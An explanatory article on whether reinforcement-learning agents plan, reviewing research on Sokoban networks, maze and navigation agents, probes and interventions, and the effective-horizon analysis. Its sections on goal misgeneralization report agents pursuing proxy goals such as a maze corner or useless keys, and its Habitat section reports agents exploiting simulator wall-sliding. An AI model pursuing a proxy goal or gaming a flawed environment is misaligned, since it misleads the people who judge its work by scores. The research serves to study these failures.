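# Why reinforcement-learning agents often reach goals without learning to plan

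## What planning means in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a maze, a board game, a simulated robot body), receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Agents trained this way can become very good at reaching goals such as finding exits, finishing puzzles and winning games of Go.

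An agent plans if, before it acts, it computes what its later moves would lead to and chooses its next move on that basis. Many agents that reach their goals seem to plan but do not. Researchers offer three main explanations: the tasks may never have required planning, training may first find a rule that takes less computation, or training may remove planning because it takes time. Other researchers have found agents that do learn to plan, above all in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin the level with one bad push. Researchers disagree about both the evidence and the meaning of "planning", since a network that counts as planning under one published definition can fail under another.

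### Rewards, values and policies

At every step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and gets back a new state and a reward. In a maze the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, so the reward for a single step carries almost no information about whether the step was a good one. The agent therefore aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and gives the later ones less weight:

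$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in $k$ steps counts as $0.9^k$ now. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes and remembers into its next action. For a small maze, it can be a table with one row per square. In most current work, it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. The square beside the exit gives no reward, but its value is high because the exit is one step away.

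Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used a common training scheme that shows how the pieces fit together. Their network has two outputs, a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a value estimate $v_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. After the agent has taken action $a_t$, having seen the history of observations $h_t$, the training algorithm compares the return $g_t$ with the estimate and changes the policy's weights in the direction

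$$(g_t - v_\theta(h_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The formula makes an action more probable in a given situation when the reward that follows is higher than estimated, and less probable when it is lower. It doesn't require the network to choose its actions in any particular way. A network that works through the consequences of every move collects the same reward as one that reacts to patterns in the picture, provided they make the same moves.

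This is an example of model-free training. In reinforcement learning, a model is anything that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Model-based methods supply a model, or have the agent learn one, and then run a procedure that uses it. Model-free training supplies neither the model nor the procedure. But the label describes only the training set-up, and a large network could in principle still develop something like a planner in its weights.

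### Foresight from stored values

An agent is in a maze with one start square and one goal. From the start, a left turn leads to the goal in 3 moves and a right turn leads there in 5. The only reward is 1, for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left route has a value of $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and the right route has a value of $0.9^5 = 0.590$.

An agent that has walked this maze often enough has stored both numbers. These are cached values, estimates of future reward that the agent learned earlier and looks up when it acts. At the start square, it looks up 0.729 and 0.590 and turns left, without working out its second or third move. It still behaves as if it had looked three moves ahead, because the values it learned in training already account for the distance to the reward.

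Such an agent need not be greedy either, in the sense of taking a nearby gain over a larger later one. If a reward of 0.3 is placed one move from the start, on a square that ends the episode, it is worth 0.27 at the start, and the agent passes it up for the goal, which is worth 0.729. If the discount factor is then lowered from 0.9 to 0.3, the nearby reward is worth 0.09 and the goal only $0.3^3 = 0.027$, so the agent takes the nearby reward once it has relearned its values. A perfect planner would take it too, because doing so now gives the highest return. Shortsighted behaviour can therefore come from the objective, and it is weak evidence about whether the agent plans.

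The difference between looking up and working out appears when the maze changes. If the discount factor is 0.9 again, the extra reward is gone, and a wall blocks the last step of the short route, the stored number for a left turn is still 0.729. The agent therefore turns left, walks two squares and bumps into the wall. A standard learning rule then moves the stored number for the step just attempted towards 0.9 times the best stored number at the square where the agent ended up. Even if the agent adopts the correction in full, the first bump only lowers the entry at the wall from 0.9 to 0.81 and leaves the entry at the start square unchanged.

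A left turn is now worth $0.9^7 = 0.478$ at best, because the agent must then step back and take the long way round, which makes 7 moves in total. The stored value of 0.729 has to fall below 0.590 before the agent chooses differently at the start, and it falls only as corrections spread back from the wall, square by square, over repeated visits.

An agent with a map that shows the new wall needs none of those visits. It traces both routes before moving, compares 0.478 with 0.590, and turns right on its first attempt. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as a key advantage of planning while acting that behaviour can adapt quickly when the model is accurate. If the map doesn't show the wall, the agent will walk into it, as the other agent does. But one collision is enough to correct the map, and every route the agent computes afterwards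 will take the wall into account.

This contrast is usually less clear than it is with a lookup table. Suppose the agent is a neural network that sees the whole maze, including the walls, and has trained on thousands of mazes with walls in different places. It may turn right at once simply because it has learned to respond to a wall in that position. The quick switch shows that the network doesn't rely on one fixed number for each turn, but it doesn't show that the network compared the two routes.

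### Planning while acting and planning while training

A third way to handle the blocked maze is for the agent to use the corrected map between attempts rather than at the start square. It simulates walks through the map and applies the ordinary learning rule to them until the stored value of a left turn falls from 0.729 to 0.478. When the next attempt begins, it looks up its stored values, as before, and turns right.

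Researchers call this background planning. It shapes the policy before the agent acts, whereas in decision-time planning the agent computes with the model when it has to choose an action. After background planning, the agent acts with a reactive policy, which picks each action directly from the current input without working out later moves.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes decision-time planning as much slower than background planning, because the agent has to search through possible futures before it picks an action. However, the model can learn from data that contain no rewards, and the agent can then use it to pursue any reward. A background planner does its computing in advance and then acts fast, but if the goal changes, it has to revise its policy before its behaviour can change.

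*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines how much planning at the moment of choice adds once an agent has trained with planning. It analyzes the components of MuZero, an agent that learns a model of its environment and searches with it. The search simulates many sequences of moves inside the model, favoring promising ones, and averages their outcomes. MuZero uses the results to choose moves during training, to produce the targets that its policy network learns to match, and to choose moves after training.

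Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off across eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scored each variant on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%. A variant that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search when acting reached a median of 46.7%. A variant that searched throughout training and then acted from its policy network alone reached 90.3%. Search at test time gave only a small boost in most tasks, though it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum.

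A network can gain most of its skill from planning during training and still act without running any search. An agent counts as planning only if it does decision-time planning, which is hard to detect because a neural network might do it internally, in a form that no programmer wrote.

### Judging by behaviour

Guez and colleagues at DeepMind ran into this difficulty with their own agent. They had trained a network on Sokoban and other puzzles with a model-free method and no special structure for planning. The network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has layers that process an image patch by patch and carry a memory from one moment to the next. It runs those layers several times before each move. Many older definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, so they exclude DRC, which has no explicit model.

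Guez and colleagues objected that definitions of this sort describe the mechanism of planning, explicit look-ahead, but leave out its effect, foresight. They asked whether a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. To leave that possibility open, they proposed treating planning as a property of an agent's behavior and named three signs of it.

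An agent that plans should generalise, because it can search from whatever position it faces. A network that has only learned to predict values will struggle in a space as large as that of all chess positions. Guez and colleagues tested generalisation on puzzles newly generated by a program, so that memorised answers were of little use.

An agent that plans should also learn from relatively little data, the researchers reasoned, because the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every position. To check this, they cut the number of Sokoban training levels from 900,000 to 10,000 and then to 1,000, and tested the agents on unseen levels.

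An agent that plans should also do better when it has more time to think. Researchers test this by adding thinking steps, which are extra rounds of computation on the same observation before the agent can act. Guez and colleagues added up to ten at the start of a level by replacing the agent's chosen moves with ones that do nothing. The resulting rise in success rate is called the planning effect.

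Their agent showed all three signs, but it is less clear how much this shows about planning, since the signs come in degrees and Guez and colleagues set no threshold. Good generalisation and quick learning can also come from a network whose structure happens to suit the puzzle. Improvement with extra thinking time seems the strongest evidence of the three, because the agent receives no new information during the extra steps, so any gain has to come from computation. Yet a network without memory gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, so it could never show this sign, whatever it computes in a single pass.

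The imitator in their own thought experiment is also a doubtful case. It would generalise if it imitates as well as supposed. But it learned from a planner's finished moves, possibly a great many, and if it produces each move in one pass, it would not benefit from extra time.

### Judging by what happens inside

The alternative is to examine the network's internals. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and found that the claim "it plans" conflated having a plan with searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a process that generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value.

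The definition of a plan is thin when taken alone. Any agent that is going to act has a sequence of future actions ahead of it, including the one with the lookup table. What matters is whether the sequence already exists inside the agent and steers it, and for this Taufeeque and colleagues define a causally represented plan. Let $z_t$ be the network's internal activity now, $s_k$ a situation that may arise later, and $a_k$ the action the agent will take there. The plan is causally represented if some simple model $m$ meets two conditions:

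- Prediction: $m$ can read the later action off the present activity, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$ on average.
- Causality: if someone changes $z_t$, the agent's later actions change to match what $m$ now reads.

Researchers test each condition with a different method. A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, trained to read a specific fact from a network's internal activity. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes that look at one square of the Sokoban board at a time and predict whether a box will leave that square and, if so, in which direction the next one will move. They limited these probes to 160 parameters each and trained others on the raw picture of the board for comparison, so that a good score would reflect information computed by the network rather than by the probe.

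An intervention is a change that researchers make to the internal activity to see whether behaviour changes accordingly. It is necessary because a network can contain information that it never uses. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that lifts the probe's reading to a chosen level $\alpha$: for activity $h$ and probe direction $p$, the new activity is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

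If the reading now says "this box goes up" and the box does go up, the plan was doing some work.

The lookup agent in the two-route maze shows why both conditions are needed. It always makes the same move on the same square, so a probe can learn the route from the squares alone, and the agent passes the prediction test. But it fails the causality test because it carries nothing forward from one step to the next, so changing its present activity doesn't affect the number it looks up or the move it makes on any later square.

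A network could meet both conditions without searching. It might hold a single plan and keep repairing it by learned rules of thumb, without considering other plans. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is probably what their network does. They report strong evidence that it causally represents a plan, but conclude only with low confidence that it does not search.

Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their definition covers only decision-time planning and does not require an explicit model, since the agent can predict consequences by any method. The agent must evaluate its plans, so the definition requires more than a causally represented plan, but it does not require search, because an agent that notices and fixes a flaw in its only plan would qualify. Of the published definitions,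 it is the closest to the ordinary sense of planning, which is working out what later moves would lead to and choosing on that basis.

The definitions agree about the clear cases and come apart on the others:

| Agent | Explicit model | Behavioural signs | Causally represented plan | Forms, evaluates and follows plans | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up stored values in one maze | No | No | No | No | No |
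| Compares both routes on a map | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies a planner's moves by recognising positions | No | In part | No | No | No |
| DRC network trained on Sokoban | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The last entry is disputed. Bush and colleagues think their network's method strongly resembles a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. But Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an internal estimate of how good each plan is, which a search would need to choose between plans, and did not find one. They acknowledge that their network may search by some other standard that their probe missed.

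The table has no row for MuZero's policy network acting with its external search switched off. The network's scores alone are not enough to add one, because a network that had learned to plan internally could have earned the same scores as one that had learned only to react.

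## How trained navigators reach goals without planning

To find out how trained navigators work, researchers move the goal, read the network's internal activity, or change that activity and watch where the agent goes. Many of the strategies they have found need no planning, such as heading for the place where the reward used to be, following walls, or collecting keys the agent has no use for. But most of this research was designed to answer other questions, and it seldom rules out planning.

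### A maze network drawn to the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The mazes came from Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generate new levels at random, so the agent could not succeed by memorising routes. Normally the cheese can be anywhere, but the researchers kept it in the top right corner throughout training and then moved it to random squares for the test. The agent went through unfamiliar mazes to the top right corner and ignored the cheese.

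The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one training rewarded. During training, going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour either goal. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, agents did better in the test as the region grew, but they still relied on location until it was quite large. In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

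These experiments show where the agent heads but not how it finds its way. Even a perfect planner could plan a route to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not address whether the network runs an optimisation process of its own.

In one experiment, the researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always against a wall at the far right. The network's value estimate was highest just in front of that wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, into positions with a lower value estimate. An agent that chose moves by comparing the estimated values of the resulting positions would have stayed at the wall. The policy could still plan using some other criterion, but it does not plan using the network's own value estimate.

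In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed the internals of one of the maze networks. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. Its input is a small colour image of the whole maze, and it has no memory. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares nearest the corner. In the test, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and they wanted to know what determines where it goes.

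Procgen mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually run together and then split at what the researchers call the decision square. They collected about 5,000 mazes with such a square and fitted a statistical model to predict which way the agent would turn. A model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

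The most interesting of the three is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. It helps predict the agent's choice even when the model already accounts for the number of steps in the walk. A planner comparing two walks would not need this distance, because the agent cannot go through walls. A network that responds to how close the cheese looks would behave this way. Still, the model gets more than one choice in six wrong, so visual closeness explains the agent's choices only in part.

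Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to positions in the maze. In 11 of the channels, the high numbers are where the cheese is. To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

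They could also redirect the agent by hand. They raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers in the layer, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the edit. To measure how well this worked, they took the direct path to each target square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)^{1/n}$$

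In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. A ten-move path that scores 0.647 has only a 1.3% chance of being completed without a wrong move. Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

The edits show where the network represents one of its goals, but not how the later layers use the goal's location to choose the right move at a junction. Those layers may respond to familiar patterns of walls. They may instead compute a new route at every step, which is possible even though the network has no memory to carry a plan from one move to the next. None of these experiments tests whether they do.

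### Blind agents that follow walls

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that see nothing, unlike an agent that views a whole maze from above. Each agent starts somewhere in a simulated copy of a real house and has to reach a point whose coordinates it knows, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. It senses only its own position and heading. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it earns reward for getting closer to the goal and for arriving. The network is an LSTM, a general-purpose design that carries a memory from step to step and has no component for maps or routes.

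In houses they had never entered, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their paths were less impressive. Researchers measure the directness of paths by SPL, which stands for success weighted by path length:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(l_i, d_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $S_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $l_i$ is the length of the agent's path. The blind agents scored 62.9%, and an agent with a depth camera scored 83.0%.

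Wijmans and colleagues compared their trained agents with the Bug algorithm, a hand-written rule modelled on insects. It heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can get past. They gave it an unfair advantage by telling it at each wall whether left or right was the better way round. It reached every goal but scored only 46% for path efficiency, so the trained agents, which scored higher, must do something more efficient.

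The blind agents do follow walls, though, for most of each attempt. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that a blind agent in an unknown house has no other way to find out where the obstacles are. To test this, they trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, and those agents stopped following walls. They memorised the shortest paths and reached the goal every time in that house but never in a new one, much like an agent that looks up stored values for one maze.

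The agents have no collision sensor, but they learned during training to record collisions in memory. A simple classifier could determine from an agent's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether its last move had hit something. Using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers, accuracy was still 96%. An agent that detects a collision and turns along the wall is reacting to what just happened, which doesn't require planning.

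But the memory also holds older information. Without any memory, the agents almost never reached the goal, and their performance kept improving until they could remember about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking. In one experiment, the researchers let an agent reach its goal, copied its final memory into a second blind agent, and trained the second agent to make the same trip. The second agent scored 85.0%, leaving out the first agent's detours and sometimes crossing floor the first had never touched. The memory was just as useful for the trip back.

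As a control, the researchers moved an untrained network along the first agent's path and used that network's memory instead. It helped no more than an empty memory. They also trained a separate network to draw the floor plan from the agent's memory. Its drawings overlapped the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it worked from the untrained network's memory.

The blind agents therefore build something like a map, which a planner would need, but having one doesn't mean they plan. The first agent builds the map while feeling its way along walls. Using the map to find shortcuts takes a second agent with its own training.

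Wijmans and colleagues also tried to predict from the agent's memory where it would go next. Predictions ten steps ahead beat chance, but predictions much further ahead did not, largely because they missed the moments when the agent turned back. The researchers point out that an agent that knew it would have to turn back would not have gone that way. But a planner with an incomplete map would have to turn back too, so the failure to find long plans in the memory is weak evidence against planning.

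For agents with a depth camera, the trained agent's memory gave better floor plans than an untrained network's by one measure and worse ones by another. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that an agent builds a map only when the task has no easier solution.

### Robots that cut through simulated walls

Agents with cameras had already found one such easier solution. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained nine agents in the Habitat simulator on the same kind of task, reaching a point with known coordinates. Each agent had a large network for processing images and an LSTM for memory. They then compared the agents over a total of 810 runs, in a simulated copy of their laboratory and on a wheeled robot in the real one.

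In Habitat, an agent that drives into a wall slides along it, as characters do in many video games, where sliding makes them easier for people to steer. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line between the agent's start and end positions. The measured path of an agent that slid around an obstacle could therefore pass through the obstacle, and some paths came out shorter than the shortest possible route. The agents learned to exploit sliding, but this doesn't work on the real robot, because a bump sensor stops its motors when it hits something.

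Success in the simulator said very little about success in the laboratory: across the nine agents, the correlation was 0.18. When Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off in the test simulator, it rose to 0.844. Three of the agents had trained with sliding on, and their SPL scores show how much they had come to rely on it:

| Sensor | Simulated buildings, sliding on | Simulated buildings, sliding off | Real laboratory |
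|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Colour camera | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

In furnished simulated buildings, the agents' scores fell by nearly half when they couldn't slide. Kadian and colleagues write that such policies fail disastrously on real robots, but the results in the last column are much milder. The laboratory was a single room with some cardboard boxes, so a robot probably had fewer occasions to slide.

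Nobody examined these agents for planning, and sliding does not show whether they plan. Sliding is the best thing to do in Habitat, so a planner with an accurate model of Habitat would slide too. But the case does show that good scores in simulated buildings can come partly from a trick for dealing with contact, which does not require foreseeing the route. The agents also have skill beyond this trick. One agent that had trained with sliding off scored 0.59 in the simulated buildings with sliding off, while a hand-written wall-follower that always knew the better way round scored 0.46. On routes longer than 10 metres, the agent scored 0.23 and the wall-follower 0.05.

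### A real robot that looks a few seconds ahead

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) looked directly for plans in a trained robot in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*. The robot has a colour camera, distance sensors, estimates of its own position and a recurrent network with a memory. It learned by model-free training in a simulator that imitates how the real robot speeds up, slows down and turns. It then reached 92.5% of its goals in a real office building. The same kind of agent reached 10% when trained without realistic motion. The full study covers 262 real-world runs.

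To look for plans, Janny and colleagues trained probes to predict the robot's future positions from its memory at a single moment. Over the next 20 decisions, about six seconds, a linear probe was off by 0.77 metres on average. They take this as evidence of plans over a short to medium horizon, since the robot's position in a few seconds depends on what it does until then.

That is reasonable, but some of the accuracy may simply come from the robot's tendency to keep moving the same way, usually towards its goal. A second probe cut the error to 0.44 metres, but it also received the goal and the robot's later actions, so its better score is weaker evidence of what was in the memory.

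Other evidence comes from a single run in a crowded building. People were standing in the doorway on the robot's route, so it tried a detour, ran into glass panels, and went back to try another door. Its value estimate fell below zero during the detour and rose sharply as soon as it abandoned the detour. Janny and colleagues describe this as apparent replanning. But the estimate would rise in the same way if it were a learned response to facing an open route, and the CoinRun agent shows that a policy's actions don't have to follow its value estimate.

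When the researchers erased the robot's memory every three seconds, its success rate fell from 100% to 75%, and it got stuck because it had no record of where it had been. But erasing the memory removes everything in it, so the drop can't show that the robot was following a plan.

The robot may well make short plans, but Janny and colleagues found no evidence of correct long-term ones. They compared 60 runs with the choices of a conventional planner that had the floor plan. The robot's decisions agreed with the planner's near doorways. On one route, where the goal was close in a straight line but a long drive away, it failed all three times. It also showed what they call "tunnel vision", driving into areas that a person could have seen were closed off.

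### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, another Procgen game, into a task that seems to call for more planning, because the agent has to collect keys in order to open chests, and only the chests bring reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that show how many keys it is carrying.

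The detours reduce the agent's total reward when later rewards count for less. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game and treats levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as exposing the problem, because an agent that values keys for themselves will open its chests late. One would expect this habit from an agent that learned "pick up keys" as a rule and never learned what the next key was for.

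In the original Heist, the agent must collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks between it and a gem. Researchers trained a small network with five convolutional layers until it had mastered the game, then put it in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Although it could have gone straight to the gem, it went to the blue key first in 93% of runs.

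They found no separate channels for each object in this network, whereas the maze network had channels for the cheese. The same channels respond to all the objects, but at different strengths. Activity is strongly negative over the parts of the level that the agent still has to visit, and it rises towards zero as the agent collects objects. In one channel, average activity rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a level.

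The overall level of activity thus works as a rough measure of progress, and changing it changes the agent's target. When the researchers added 4.8 to every number in one layer, the agent went for the green key in 94% of runs, as it would after picking up the blue one. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but in only 52% of runs. When they instead set the activity over three arms of the cross to zero, the agent always went into the fourth.

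This looks like a learned sequence, with each step triggered by the state of the level. It is good evidence against one kind of planning, in which the agent compares the ways to reach the gem and takes the shortest. But a planner that had wrongly learned that the gem always needs three keys would make the same mistake. The experiments also concern which object the agent chooses, so they don't show how it finds its way there. Most of them used a single snapshot of the network during training.

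Language models can make a similar mistake. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model receives a whole grid as text, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and has to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers showed it the whole grid because language models shown only part of one did badly and often returned to areas they had already explored.

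When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of grids, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. This didn't improve its success rate, which was 71.4% in these grids and 75.5% when there was no key. The researchers suspect that the model learned to link keys with goals from its training text, where keys in games are nearly always useful.

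Going for the useless key does not show that this model fails to plan. The researchers trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. Before the model wrote its reasoning, the probe got the next four moves all correct 13% of the time, well above chance. After the reasoning, that figure fell to 9%, but the probe's accuracy on the very next move rose from 40% to 54%. The researchers also reconstructed the grid from the model's activity, and 58% of the model's mistakes were the best move on that inaccurate version of the grid. These results are correlational, since nobody changed the activity to see whether the moves would change with it. They suggest that the model plans a short way ahead using an inaccurate map and still tends to go for keys.

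A language model's training task also affects what it learns about space. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained versions of the small model GPT-2 on grids, without reinforcement learning. A model trained to predict random walks formed a map-like representation of the grid. Models trained to reach goals by the shortest path learned a narrower skill. They formed no such map and depended on explicit directions in the text.

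### A network that fills in dead ends

The last case is a recurrent network that solves mazes without moving through them. Its training was supervised, meaning that it learned from examples paired with correct answers. Each example was a picture of a 9 × 9 maze with a start and a goal, and the correct answer was the same picture with the route in white and everything else in black. The network runs the same layers repeatedly. During training it had to answer after a random number of repetitions, which pushed it towards a method that makes progress quickly.

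A researcher applied the trained network to a 33 × 33 maze and watched its output change over 40 rounds. The network appeared to be filling in dead ends, a well-known way of solving mazes. The small maze below shows how this works. S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall, and more walls surround the grid.

```
S A B J C D G
# # # K # # #
# # M L N # #
```

The network first marks S and G as positive. It marks M and N as negative, because each has walls on three sides and so cannot lie on the way from S to G. The marks then spread along the corridors. The network marks a junction only after all but one of its branches have marks. The junction becomes negative if those marks are all negative, and positive otherwise.

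| Round | New positive squares | New negative squares |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S, G | M, N |
| 1 | A, D | L |
| 2 | B, C | K |
| 3 | J | none |

L is a junction with two dead-end branches, so it becomes negative in round 1, and K then becomes negative too. J stays unmarked at first. By round 3, it has positive squares on both sides and a negative one below, so it becomes positive. The positive squares now form the route S, A, B, J, C, D, G.

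The network does not plan on its own, because it has no moves to choose. But together with a simple walker that follows the white squares, it forms a system that plans in the ordinary sense. Before the first step, the system has determined that turning down at J leads nowhere, and the walker goes straight on for that reason.

The method is not search, because the network never compares candidate routes or estimates how good a route is. It doesn't need to, since a maze without loops has only one route to find. If the maze had a loop, two routes could remain after the method eliminated all the dead ends, and it could not tell which was shorter. This description of the method is based on watching the network's output, and no intervention was done to confirm it.

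The network's supervised training makes the result harder to apply to reinforcement learning. The correct answers showed the whole route, so the network had to get every square right, including those furthest from the start, whereas an agent that learns from reward needs to get only its next move right. The result does show that a few layers, run repeatedly, are enough to compute a complete path through a maze. The best evidence so far on whether reward alone would lead a network to such a method comes from agents trained on Sokoban.

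## The view that most tasks do not require planning

An agent may never learn to plan because its task doesn't require it. If the agent has learned to estimate how much reward to expect after each action, it only has to pick the action with the highest estimate. On this view, estimates that are easy to learn are good enough in most benchmark tasks, so working out later moves would not change what the agent does.

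In one sense, no task requires planning. Perfect values already account for everything that can follow an action, so an agent that had them would never need to look ahead, even in chess. The view that most tasks do not require planning is therefore informative only if good enough values are easy to get. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested a strong version of this view in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* by checking how often an agent could act perfectly using the values of an agent that moves at random.

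### The values of random play

How much an action is worth depends on what the agent does afterwards. For a policy $\pi$, the Q-function gives the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then follows $\pi$ until the last step, $T$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_t + R_{t+1} + \dots + R_T\right]$$

The random policy gives every action the same probability in every state. The one-step rule looks up the random policy's Q-values for the current state and takes the action with the highest value. Researchers call this rule greedy, although it does not favor near-term rewards.

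Random play can guide perfect play because a good move usually helps even a player who moves at random afterward. If two people choose all their chess moves at random, the one who starts with an extra queen will still win more often.

Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 environments from three popular benchmarks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen levels and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. All are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The researchers computed exact Q-values by using a program to visit every state an agent could reach, up to tens of millions per environment. They also trained agents in each environment for five million steps with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used model-free algorithm.

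| One-step rule on random-play values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 | 51 |

The one-step rule was optimal in about two-thirds of the environments. PPO solved 77% of those environments but only 29% of the rest. So PPO mostly succeeds where an agent could act optimally without planning or knowing how valuable each action would be under skilled play.

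Part of this result follows from how the tasks are set up. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the one-step rule is optimal whenever the only reward is a fixed amount for reaching a goal. An action's value is above zero if the agent can still reach the goal afterward, because random play will get there with some small probability, and zero otherwise. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value therefore never puts a reachable goal out of reach.

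All 33 MiniGrid tasks are of this kind, so they were certain to pass. Without them, the rule is optimal in 71 of 122 environments, or 58%. Because later rewards are not discounted, a slow route to the goal earns as much as a fast one, so "optimal" in these tasks means arriving before time runs out, which is an easier standard than finding the shortest path.

### A bridge that random play undervalues

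The one-step rule fails when a large reward lies behind a series of moves that random play usually gets wrong. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 2, which ends the episode, or try to cross a bridge to reach a reward of 10. To cross, it must choose between two planks three times in a row. One plank in each pair holds, and the other breaks and ends the episode with no reward.

A random player survives all three choices one time in eight, so the bridge is worth 10/8 = 1.25 under random play. An agent following the one-step rule therefore takes the 2, but only because the rule values the bridge as if the agent would choose at random while crossing it.

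The remedy is to assume that the agent will choose its next action well and play randomly only after that. This is one step of value iteration. If $Q^1$ is the random policy's Q-function and action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, then

$$Q^{k+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q^{k}(s',a').$$

Each step removes one choice from chance and gives it to a careful player:

| Depth $k$ | Plank choices left to chance | Value of the bridge | Better option |
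|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10/8 = 1.25 | Safe reward of 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 | Bridge |
| 3 | 1 | 10/2 = 5 | Bridge |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | Bridge |

One more step of lookahead reverses the decision. It is also enough for the rest of the task, because once the agent is on the bridge, the plank that breaks is always worth zero. But a longer bridge needs more lookahead. With ten choices instead of three, the bridge is worth less than 0.01 under random play, and the agent has to search to depth 9 before its estimate of the bridge's value exceeds 2.

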